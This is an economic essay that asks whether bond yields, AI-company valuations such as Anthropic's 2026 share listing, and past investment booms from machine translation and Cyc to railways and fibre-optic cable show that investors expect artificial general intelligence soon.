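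Real rates did rise. In February 2026, the US government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.473%. In August it sold more of the same bonds at 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). That half-point rise cut the bonds' price by about a tenth. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

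Someone who took the 2023 advice and bet against long-term bonds would therefore have made money. But the profit wouldn't show that the reasoning behind the advice was right, because yields can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

Several of those reasons were present in 2026. Tipswatch attributes higher yields to the inflation shock from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, also points to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if no lender believes in AGI, because it increases the demand for savings. When yields rise because AI companies are borrowing, the rise is an effect of the investment boom, so treating it as separate evidence for AGI would count the boom twice.

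Analysts at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think AI raised yields mostly by leading investors to expect more growth, rather than through AI companies' debt, and they consider inflation and government deficits more important than AI. The ordinary 10-year yield, which includes compensation for expected inflation, had risen from about 4.3% early in the year to 5.34% by the start of October, and a fifth of that rise is about 0.2 percentage points. Under the assumptions in the table above, a chance of less than 3% that growth will jump to 30% in five years would be enough to produce that increase.

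The economist Robin Brooks doubts that AI explains even that much, arguing in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that data on American saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit. In early November, AI shares fell sharply amid worries about stricter rules for data centres. If the AI boom had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen too, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) finds that they hardly moved. This is better evidence against the borrowing explanation than against ING's, because stricter rules might reduce the number of data centres that companies build next year without changing investors' expectations of growth over the next 30 years.

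Two other findings make inflation a less likely explanation for the rise. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in 10-year yields since late February was in real yields. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that much of the year's rise came from higher expected short-term interest rates. Investors would expect higher short-term rates if they expected an AI boom, but also if they expected the Federal Reserve to fight inflation caused by a war.

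Even if AI explained the whole rise of 1.3 percentage points in the 10-year real yield since the end of 2022, the same assumptions would imply only about a 16% chance of the jump to 30% growth. That estimate is unreliable because the formula is too crude. With ordinary growth and no AGI, it gives a real rate of 3%, which is almost exactly today's yield but nearly twice the yield at the end of 2022. Something the formula leaves out, such as ageing populations or strong demand for safe assets, must have been holding rates down. Chow and colleagues reply that explosive growth would outweigh these factors. That is reasonable if investors are certain of explosive growth, but not if they think there is only a small chance of it.

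Yields in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than yields in 2022 were, but they still don't suggest that most investors are confident of explosive growth. In a March 2026 interview, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Real yields have risen by more than half a percentage point since July.

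### What happens to yields when a new model comes out?

Many things affect the level of interest rates, but a sudden change around an AI announcement is easier to link to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

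Bond yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. If AI progress raises expected growth, and growth raises interest rates, yields should have risen instead.

Many other events move bond markets, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields changed around them. After they corrected for testing bonds of many maturities, a result as extreme as the real one came up about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on each side of a release. With 30 trading days on each side, it came up about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

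The pattern was clearer when the releases were split into good and bad news for AI progress, based on a Metaculus forecast of when the first "general" AI system will arrive. The median forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 good-news releases. Chance would produce a result that extreme less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date shifted closer by a larger amount, though only in the shorter window.

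The result held up fairly well in other checks. It persisted after controlling for economic news and stock-market volatility, and after removing any single release, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But removing some combinations of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant. More than half of the releases came in 2025, often so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

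The timing is also slightly odd, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news may have leaked, since some outsiders had early access. The evaluation group METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. It is less clear how enough bond traders would have heard the news two or three weeks ahead to move one of the world's largest markets.

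The declines also can't simply be added up. Thirty declines of 0.1 percentage points would total 3 points, but the 10-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.06% in July 2025, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*. Other forces must have raised yields by more, or the declines must have faded after the six weeks the study measured.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

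The simplest explanation for the fall in real rates is that investors expect less growth or see less risk of extinction, since a rise in either raises rates in the same formula. Using a σ of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, which could be extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs savings, by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by σ.

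An earlier version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, emphasised the explanation that each new model disappointed investors who had hoped for more, or reassured those who had feared the worst. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted that version's abstract and answered the question in its own title with "No".

That is hard to believe of the releases that made Metaculus forecasters expect AGI sooner. The implied change is also very large. Across 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. A change in the risk of extreme events can't be the whole explanation either. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both become worthless after human extinction, so a change in that risk should affect their prices equally, but the price of long-term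 ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones.

Several economists have proposed that AI can raise growth and lower interest rates at the same time. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), includes people who own different amounts of shares. AI that automates most work makes shareholders richer, while people who live mainly on wages may become poorer. Those who expect to become poorer want to save more, preferably in safe bonds. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

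In 2023, Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less. They reasoned that wealthy people's decisions dominate asset prices, so if a small group expected to become extremely rich, its wish to spend now would raise interest rates. The disagreement is therefore about whether the price of safe bonds is set by the people who will gain most from AI, in which case rates should rise, or by those who fear for their wages, in which case they should fall.

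AI could also lower rates by making wealthy people richer. They spend a smaller share of their income than others do, so they would save much of the gain and put some of it into government bonds. Ricardo Caballero's model of an AI boom works partly this way. Unlike Maresca's explanation, it doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron have proposed another possible explanation, that AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the debt easier to repay, so lenders would accept a lower yield. If this were right, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall when AI news is good. Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent movement in that price, which is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out.

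A related study by Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of models that companies keep to themselves, but rose around the release of models that anyone can download. This fits the explanations based on who benefits, because downloadable models spread the gains more widely. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI news always raises growth expectations and that higher growth expectations always lower yields.

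None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases but also by 0.5 points around the others.

The study is good evidence that investors think AI matters to the whole economy, since there is no other obvious reason for government bond prices to move when a new chatbot is released. It is much weaker evidence about when they expect AGI. In the study, "transformative" means having a large and lasting effect on living standards, which AI could have without being able to do most jobs.

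The study also weakens the original test. If good news about AI can lower interest rates, then neither the low yields of 2022 nor the high yields of 2026 show whether investors expected AGI soon. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper keeps the link between growth and real rates and presents new evidence for it from many countries. But Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that greater uncertainty can lower rates by making people save more as a precaution, and their appendix lists models in which AI could raise growth without raising yields.

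### What do share prices add?

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond yields. They can rise because a company that builds AGI could earn enormous profits, but they fall if investors expect AI to cause human extinction, so optimism and fear can cancel out. They can also fall when investors become more optimistic.

The reason is that growth affects share prices in two ways. It raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them. If dividends grow forever at the same rate as the economy, and we ignore risk,

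price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (r − g)

Without extinction risk, r is ρ + σg, so this becomes

price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (ρ + (σ − 1) × g)

If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, shares cost 100 times their yearly dividend whatever the growth rate. If σ is 2 instead, they cost about 33 times the dividend when growth is 2%, but only about 3 times when growth is 30%. Economists don't agree on the right value of σ, so they can't tell from theory alone whether explosive growth would raise or lower share prices.

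Andrews and Farboodi also looked at share prices around the 30 model releases. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, which supplies chips to several of the leading laboratories, moved in a consistent way. Investors may still have reacted to the news, because a new model can increase demand for chips and also show that a laboratory needs fewer of them than people thought.

The share price of a single AI company is more informative about that company, because the company can grow much faster than the economy. Investors could not buy shares in a leading independent laboratory on a stock exchange until 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks that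 handled the sale then bought another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

The shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the sale price. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the company's value at that price at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13.4 billion. Perhaps only the larger count includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later. By either measure, the company was worth at least seven times its September 2025 valuation of $183 billion.

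### Could Anthropic be worth this much without AGI?

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, expect no dividends for five years, and expect profits to grow by 3% a year after that. Anthropic would then need annual profits of about $150 billion to $200 billion by the early 2030s to justify a value of $1.3 trillion to $1.75 trillion. At a 30% profit margin, that would require annual sales of roughly $500 billion to $650 billion, or about half a percent of world output.

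That would be five or six times what the leading AI companies together earn now, so the forecast is very optimistic. But a company could reach such sales with AI that falls well short of AGI.

Anthropic's valuation would be much higher if investors were confident that it would build AGI. Suppose it did so within five years and then kept 1% of today's world output as profit, about $1.2 trillion a year. With the same required return and growth, it would be worth around $10.6 trillion now. If the company would otherwise be worthless, its actual price implies a 12–17% chance of this outcome. If it would otherwise be worth $1 trillion from ordinary AI products, the implied chance falls to 3–8%. Since nobody knows what the company would be worth without AGI, we can't tell from its share price how likely investors think AGI is. Wachter and Wachter's estimate from the S&P 500 of a 4% yearly chance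 of another productivity jump has the same weakness.

A low share price would not have shown that investors doubted AGI either, since they might have expected competitors or governments to take most of the profits.

Investors also disagreed about the price. The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, but within hours the company had lost about 15% of its peak value. A commentator quoted by CBS News attributed this to the company's enormous potential and "wildly different opinions" about how profitable it would be. Investors probably learned nothing that afternoon that would much change estimates of when AGI will arrive.

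Some investors may pay more for a share than they expect it to earn, because they want protection against AI. For example, a programmer who fears losing work to AI might buy Anthropic shares because they would gain value when the programmer most needed money. Andrews and Farboodi cite Andrew Chen's 2026 paper *Hedging the Singularity*, which discusses this demand for protection as a reason AI progress might raise share prices.

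Such hedging can greatly distort the probability that a price seems to imply. Suppose an investment pays $100 if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise, and everyone thinks the chance is 10%. Ignoring interest, it would cost $10 if money were equally useful to buyers whether or not AGI arrived. If buyers expect AGI to take their jobs, making a dollar three times as useful to them, they would pay $25. If they expect AGI to make them so rich that a dollar would be only a third as useful, they would pay less than $4.

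## Did earlier investment booms predict technical success?

Budgets and asset prices indicate only roughly what investors expect, and investors who do expect AGI may be wrong. Earlier booms offer some evidence about how often people who fund a new technology are right about it. Their accuracy about dates matters most for a forecast of AGI.

### Machine translation and the first cuts

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Its designers had built the system for those sentences, using 250 words and word endings and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might translate several languages in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years", as Hutchins (2004) recounts in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*.

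US government agencies then paid for about a decade of research. In 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, to review the results. Its 1966 report puts the cost at about $20 million over ten years (chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, National Academies Press). Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure was nearer $12–13 million, because some of the money paid for computer equipment and unrelated research.

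The committee estimated that people took twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation. Counting readers' time, it calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and substantial American funding stopped for about 20 years.

Nothing like the translation Dostert had described existed by the date he gave, although two laboratories were using a rough Georgetown system by 1963. Free translation reached the web in 1997, and neural networks made it reasonably fluent around 2016, nearly 60 years after Dostert's date.

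Researchers made even larger promises about AI in general. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council, which funded British research. In his survey, published in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), he wrote that respected scientists had told him an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

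Lighthill thought most of the field had disappointed its own researchers, mainly because of the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 10 billion possible sequences to consider after ten steps, and 100 billion after eleven. A computer ten times as fast could therefore search only one step further in the same time. British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

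The cuts were also an unreliable guide to technical success. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress restricted military research funding in 1973 because of concerns dating from the Vietnam War. Meanwhile, membership of the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Lighthill also thought that computer recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s neural networks developed at Bell Labs were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

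### The boom of the 1980s

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Its owner, the computer maker DEC, said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions of dollars in 1988.

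DEC's XCON worked, but few other companies could repeat its success. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Most customers could not afford that kind of support, and the market collapsed.

Some researchers had seen this coming. At the field's main American conference in 1984, when investment was growing rapidly, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. His worst case for the next five years included failed start-ups, self-driving military vehicles that never worked and a general loss of funding. According to Haigh, most of this had happened by the end of the decade. The level of investment in 1984 did not reflect this unease among informed researchers.

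Governments spent heavily as well. In 1982 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. The project cost 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, although the Los Angeles Times (1989) had described it as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the American Moon programme. The engineers built new parallel computers, but by 1992 the industry had moved in another direction and Japanese companies did not want the technology. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times article that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The same article lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as a benefit. Computers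 that could hold a general conversation arrived about 30 years after the project ended.

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, replied in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme. Its showpieces were a robotic vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. Haigh writes that the plan assumed existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Work on speech recognition went well, but DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the programme, attributes the problems to bottlenecks that money may not have been able to remove at the time. The programme did have some value. DARPA's director later said that a scheduling tool used in the 1991 Gulf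 War had justified the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

Cyc came closest to aiming at general intelligence. Its founder, Doug Lenat, wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. According to Haigh, Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from a consortium of American companies. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc puts the total much lower, at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades. The larger figures may describe the whole consortium, since 400 people would do 2,000 person-years of work in five years. On either account, Cyc received at least as much labour as Lenat had asked for. It now has 30 million rules, but it has never been able to teach itself most of what people know.

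The decisions to fund these projects were linked. Fear of Japan's project helped to start both Strategic Computing and the consortium that paid for Cyc. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the campaign for an American response, also co-founded three AI companies. The three large programmes therefore reflected much the same judgement that intelligent machines were near, rather than three separate ones.

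### Self-driving cars

After DARPA gave up on its vehicle, researchers kept working on the problem with less money. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed DARPA's desert race, which had a $2 million prize, according to Army Technology. Google hired several of the leading competitors and began its own project in 2009.

The large investments came later, including roughly $80 billion that Brookings researchers counted between 2014 and 2017. Many of the promises had deadlines. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years.

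Google's project, now a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, or about 21 million a year. That is about 2.5% of the 828 million rides Lyft gave in 2024, and Lyft is much smaller than Uber. Zimmer's prediction is already five years late and still far from coming true.

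Investors in self-driving cars have had mixed results. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. But investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, so its owner, Alphabet, may make a large profit.

The forecasts failed mainly because a car that drives well enough for an impressive demonstration can still be years from being safe enough to sell. In 2015 Google's test drivers in California had to take over about once every 1,244 miles. In 2016 they took over once every 5,128 miles. Anyone who expected another fourfold improvement would have predicted more than 20,000 miles for 2017, but the figure was 5,596. By comparison, American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. These numbers are only a rough guide to how safe the cars were,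 because most takeovers would not have led to a crash and the test routes changed from year to year.

The boom in self-driving cars is a close precedent for the present one. Some of the same companies were spending the money, they used neural networks, and the basic approach turned out to be right. Yet most of the predicted dates were wrong by years. AI that works on a computer may be easier to develop, because a programmer can test faulty code and run it again, while a collision cannot be undone. But AGI must cover thousands of occupations, and some of them, such as surgery, allow as little room for error as driving.

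### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Outside AI, two of the largest investment booms paid for technology that worked. In the 1840s, Britain's Parliament approved well over 8,000 miles of new railway in three years. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national output, according to the mathematician and historian Andrew Odlyzko. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, and railways changed how the country travelled and traded. Yet share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. Companies had built competing lines and underestimated their costs, and they left about a third of the approved mileage unbuilt.

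The telecoms boom followed a similar course after Congress opened the American industry to more competition in 1996. Companies spent more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, on cables, switches and wireless networks. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP. Many executives justified the cables by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

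The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko showed that growth had since slowed to a doubling about once a year. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic nearly 2,000 times in three years, while doubling every year multiplies it eight times. By 2001 most of the new fibre carried no traffic. WorldCom, whose internet division had helped to spread the claim, went bankrupt in 2002, and telecoms shares lost about $2 trillion in value. Video and cloud computing later used much of the fibre capacity, often under new owners who had bought it cheaply.

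The telecoms companies were right that people would want far more data, but they mistook a short burst of growth for a lasting trend. AI forecasts that extend a few years of rapid progress could be wrong for the same reason. This error is less likely for training compute, because that trend has lasted much longer than the 100-day doubling did. It is no less likely for revenue or for abilities that researchers have measured only since 2024.

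### How the booms compare

| Boom | Money | Did the technology work? | Did investors gain? | Was the promised date right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954–66 | $12–20 million from the US government | Poorly then, well by about 2016 | Little direct benefit | No, nearly 60 years late |
| General AI research, 1960–73 | Mostly US military money, no reliable total | No, but it produced useful programming languages | No direct return | No, Simon's date passed in 1985 |
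| Expert systems, 1980s | Billions of dollars in yearly sales at the peak | Yes, for a few narrow tasks | Some users saved money, most suppliers failed | No single date |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | About $417 million | New computers, but none that could converse | Little, apart from trained engineers | No, about 30 years late |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Partly | Disputed | No, about 20 years late for vehicles |
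| Cyc, from 1984 | $200–500 million | Not as a system that teaches itself | Little | No, far more work than estimated |
| Self-driving cars, from about 2015 | At least $80 billion by mid-2017 | Yes, in some cities | Large losses for many, a possible large gain for Alphabet | No, 3 years late for a small service and longer for wide use |
| British railways, 1844–50 | About 7% of national output in the peak year | Yes | Mostly losses | Partly, a third of the lines never opened |
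| US telecoms, 1996–2002 | More than $500 billion | Yes | Heavy losses | No, traffic grew far more slowly |

The technology worked in both of the booms that absorbed more than 1% of national output, probably because it already worked before the boom began. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway had carried passengers since 1830, and optical fibre had carried telephone calls since 1977. Investors were paying for more of an existing technology, and their spending was a good sign that it would spread.

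In the same way, today's spending is good evidence that existing AI is useful and that many more people will use it. It is weaker evidence that artificial general intelligence, which does not yet exist, is near. Nobody could have used Victorian spending on railways to predict when the car would be invented. The comparison is imperfect, because building more railways never turned trains into cars, whereas training a larger AI model often gives it new abilities.

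The AI programmes that had a target all missed it. One reason is that people choose targets partly to raise money. Good Science Project quotes the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman on how DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold Strategic Computing to Congress. Cooper thought a better "technology base" meant little to outsiders, so DARPA had to promise specific military machines by specific dates. Funders also choose between competing proposals, and a researcher who promises results in five years has an advantage over one who honestly says thirty. Even if researchers' private estimates were right on average, the funded projects would tend to be those with dates that were too early.

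Today's AI companies have the same reasons to be optimistic in public. Their record so far is better, since models have passed some difficult tests, such as FrontierMath, much sooner than outside forecasters expected. But passing a mathematics test early does not show that AI will replace most workers on time, and the companies that promised self-driving cars missed their deadlines.

### Breakthroughs that cost little

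Some of the most important advances came from projects that spent very little. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Google's researchers trained the largest version of the first transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen contrasts DARPA's huge spending on AI during the Strategic Computing years with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed in the same period with almost no financial support.

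Investors in the 1980s boom also largely passed over neural networks, the method that later succeeded. A leading 1983 AI textbook took two sentences to dismiss learning by networks that start out random, on the grounds that no attempt had had "any degree of success". Three years later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, the procedure that still trains neural networks. Researchers continued this work when funding was scarce, often under names such as pattern recognition because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean something else.

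These examples make the breakthroughs look cheaper than they were. The Toronto researchers trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that nearly 49,000 online workers had helped to sort. They used chips that Nvidia had developed with money from video game players, and software that Nvidia had spent years building. Other people had already paid for most of what they needed. Berners-Lee likewise built the web on an internet that DARPA had helped to create.

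Cheap successes are also easy to pick out afterwards. Thousands of small research groups spent as little as the AlexNet team without producing a breakthrough. Low spending neither signals a coming breakthrough nor rules one out. In 2011, nobody could have predicted from yearly spending that image recognition was about to improve so quickly. The money came after AlexNet's result, and investment has tended to follow results since then. For example, companies multiplied their spending on language models after ChatGPT showed that people wanted to use them.

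If investment usually follows a breakthrough, a boom is mostly evidence about the last advance. Investment can still help bring about the next one, and leading models now cost too much for any university group to train. Turning AlexNet's methods into today's models took 14 years and hundreds of billions of dollars, so the cheap breakthroughs don't show that AGI itself could be cheap. But they suggest that if AGI needs another idea as basic as the transformer, we can't predict when someone will have it from the size of the data centres.

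### Is this boom too large to compare?

Sarma and colleagues argue that earlier AI booms are a poor guide because they were so small. But they compare a whole industry with a single project, Cyc, and a fairer comparison would include more of the 1980s boom.

The Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing and Cyc together cost about $1.9 billion, using the higher figure for Cyc. Prices have risen about 2.7-fold since the late 1980s, so that is about $5 billion in today's money, or $500 million a year for a decade. The five largest American spenders plan to invest about $800 billion in 2026, about 1,600 times that yearly figure. Much of that investment has little to do with AGI, but the $23 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on computing in 2025 was still about 45 times the yearly cost of the three older programmes. Including the private expert-systems industry would make the gap smaller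 but not close it.

Sarma and colleagues are therefore right that the scale is new for AI, though it isn't new for investment in general. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the 2026 spending forecast equals about 2.4% of US GDP. That is a larger share than telecoms reached at its peak, but only about a third of the share Britain spent on railways in 1847. This size makes the current boom look more like railways and fibre than like Cyc. The technology was sound in both of those booms, but most investors did badly and the forecasts of demand were too high.

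Today's leading AI companies take in about $100 billion a year, while DEC's expert systems saved it $40 million. Customers who pay that much have presumably found something that works. But telecoms companies in the United States took in about $300 billion in 2000 and still built far more than their customers needed. Revenue shows that AI is useful, which few people now doubt, but it isn't evidence of how close the products are to AGI.

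A stronger reason to think this boom is different is that researchers can now use scaling laws to estimate what extra money will buy. In the 1980s, nobody had a formula that related the number of rules in an expert system to its ability. Adding rules often made a system harder to maintain, and Cyc's staff found it impossible to keep one huge set of facts consistent.

Strategic Computing shows the limits of this argument. Its planners also believed that better hardware would make existing methods work. They were right that AI needed far more computing power, but wrong about the methods. Self-driving vehicles arrived only after researchers replaced hand-written rules with learning from data. The scaling laws are much better evidence than DARPA had in 1983, but they predict a model's errors rather than what it will be able to do.

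### How much can nine cases show?

Six of the AI programmes in the table had a target date or an estimate of the work needed, and all six missed it. If they were a random sample of independent projects, a true success rate as high as about 39% would be consistent with this record, because at that rate six failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. But historians write about these booms because they ended badly, so the sample is not random, and three of the six programmes began partly in response to one another, so they are not independent.

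The answer depends on the choice of cases. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and produced an atomic bomb in 1945, three years after it began in earnest. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon in 1969, within the deadline President Kennedy set in 1961. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished two years early, for less than its $3 billion budget. Adding these three to the six AI programmes raises the share that met their dates from zero to a third.

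Even among British railway booms, investors' results differed. Odlyzko has shown that the railway mania of the 1830s, which also looked reckless at the time, eventually earned its investors good returns. Many railway investors in the 1840s had that success in mind.

The projects that finished on time had precise goals, and scientists already understood the main principles. The Human Genome Project is the most encouraging precedent for AI companies, because researchers could already read short stretches of DNA in 1990 and mainly needed to do so faster and more cheaply. The most discouraging is the machine translation system of 1954, whose six rules and 250 words could never have grown into a general translator, however much the government had paid. The genome project is the better guide if current AI methods need only more compute and gradual improvement, but if they lack a basic idea, the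 wait would probably be longer and less predictable. The amount of investment does not show which is the case.

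## What would a fall in AI investment tell us?

If heavy investment in AI is a sign that AGI is near, a collapse in investment might be a sign that it is far off. A collapse would also leave laboratories with less money for chips and experiments, which could delay AGI whatever caused it. A collapse became less hypothetical in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares crashed in China and then fell sharply in the United States, although the biggest technology companies were spending more on data centres than ever.

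### The finances of the boom in late 2026

Whether AI investment is already falling depends on the measure. Funding for AI companies fell from $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third, according to Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. Capital spending kept rising over the same months. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. A few very large deals can make funding totals swing widely. Even at the third quarter's pace, a full year of funding would exceed the $345 billion of private investment that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, though the two counts may not include the same deals.

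Some of the companies can no longer pay for the spending out of their earnings. Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending. The third-quarter figures below come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese news report on the companies' results.

| Company | Free cash flow, $ billion | Cloud revenue, $ billion | Cloud growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
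| Amazon | −33.5 | 46.0 | 39% |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | 30.7 | 103% |
| Meta | −2.1 | – | – |
| Microsoft | 18.6 | 33.2 | 48% |

Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. That sum is approximate because they define capital spending differently. Alphabet's figure also reflects a $5.2 billion European fine and a growing stock of chips for sale. The credit-rating agency S&P Global expects six large builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by about 2029.

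None of the four is close to running out of money. Meta alone has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But Phillips points out that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it, whereas the companies could previously pay for everything themselves.

Much of the new money is debt. A Federal Reserve measure of debt for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Companies have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and made more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and commitments could total just over $4 trillion.

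### Is it a bubble or a shortage?

People who think the boom is a bubble worry most about companies that finance their own customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Minevich argues that such deals can support real growth but also make independent demand look stronger than it is, and that one default could spread quickly. In October, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, and Reuters reported a nearly 63% chance that the company would default within five years. Minevich still expects AI to greatly benefit the economy in the long run.

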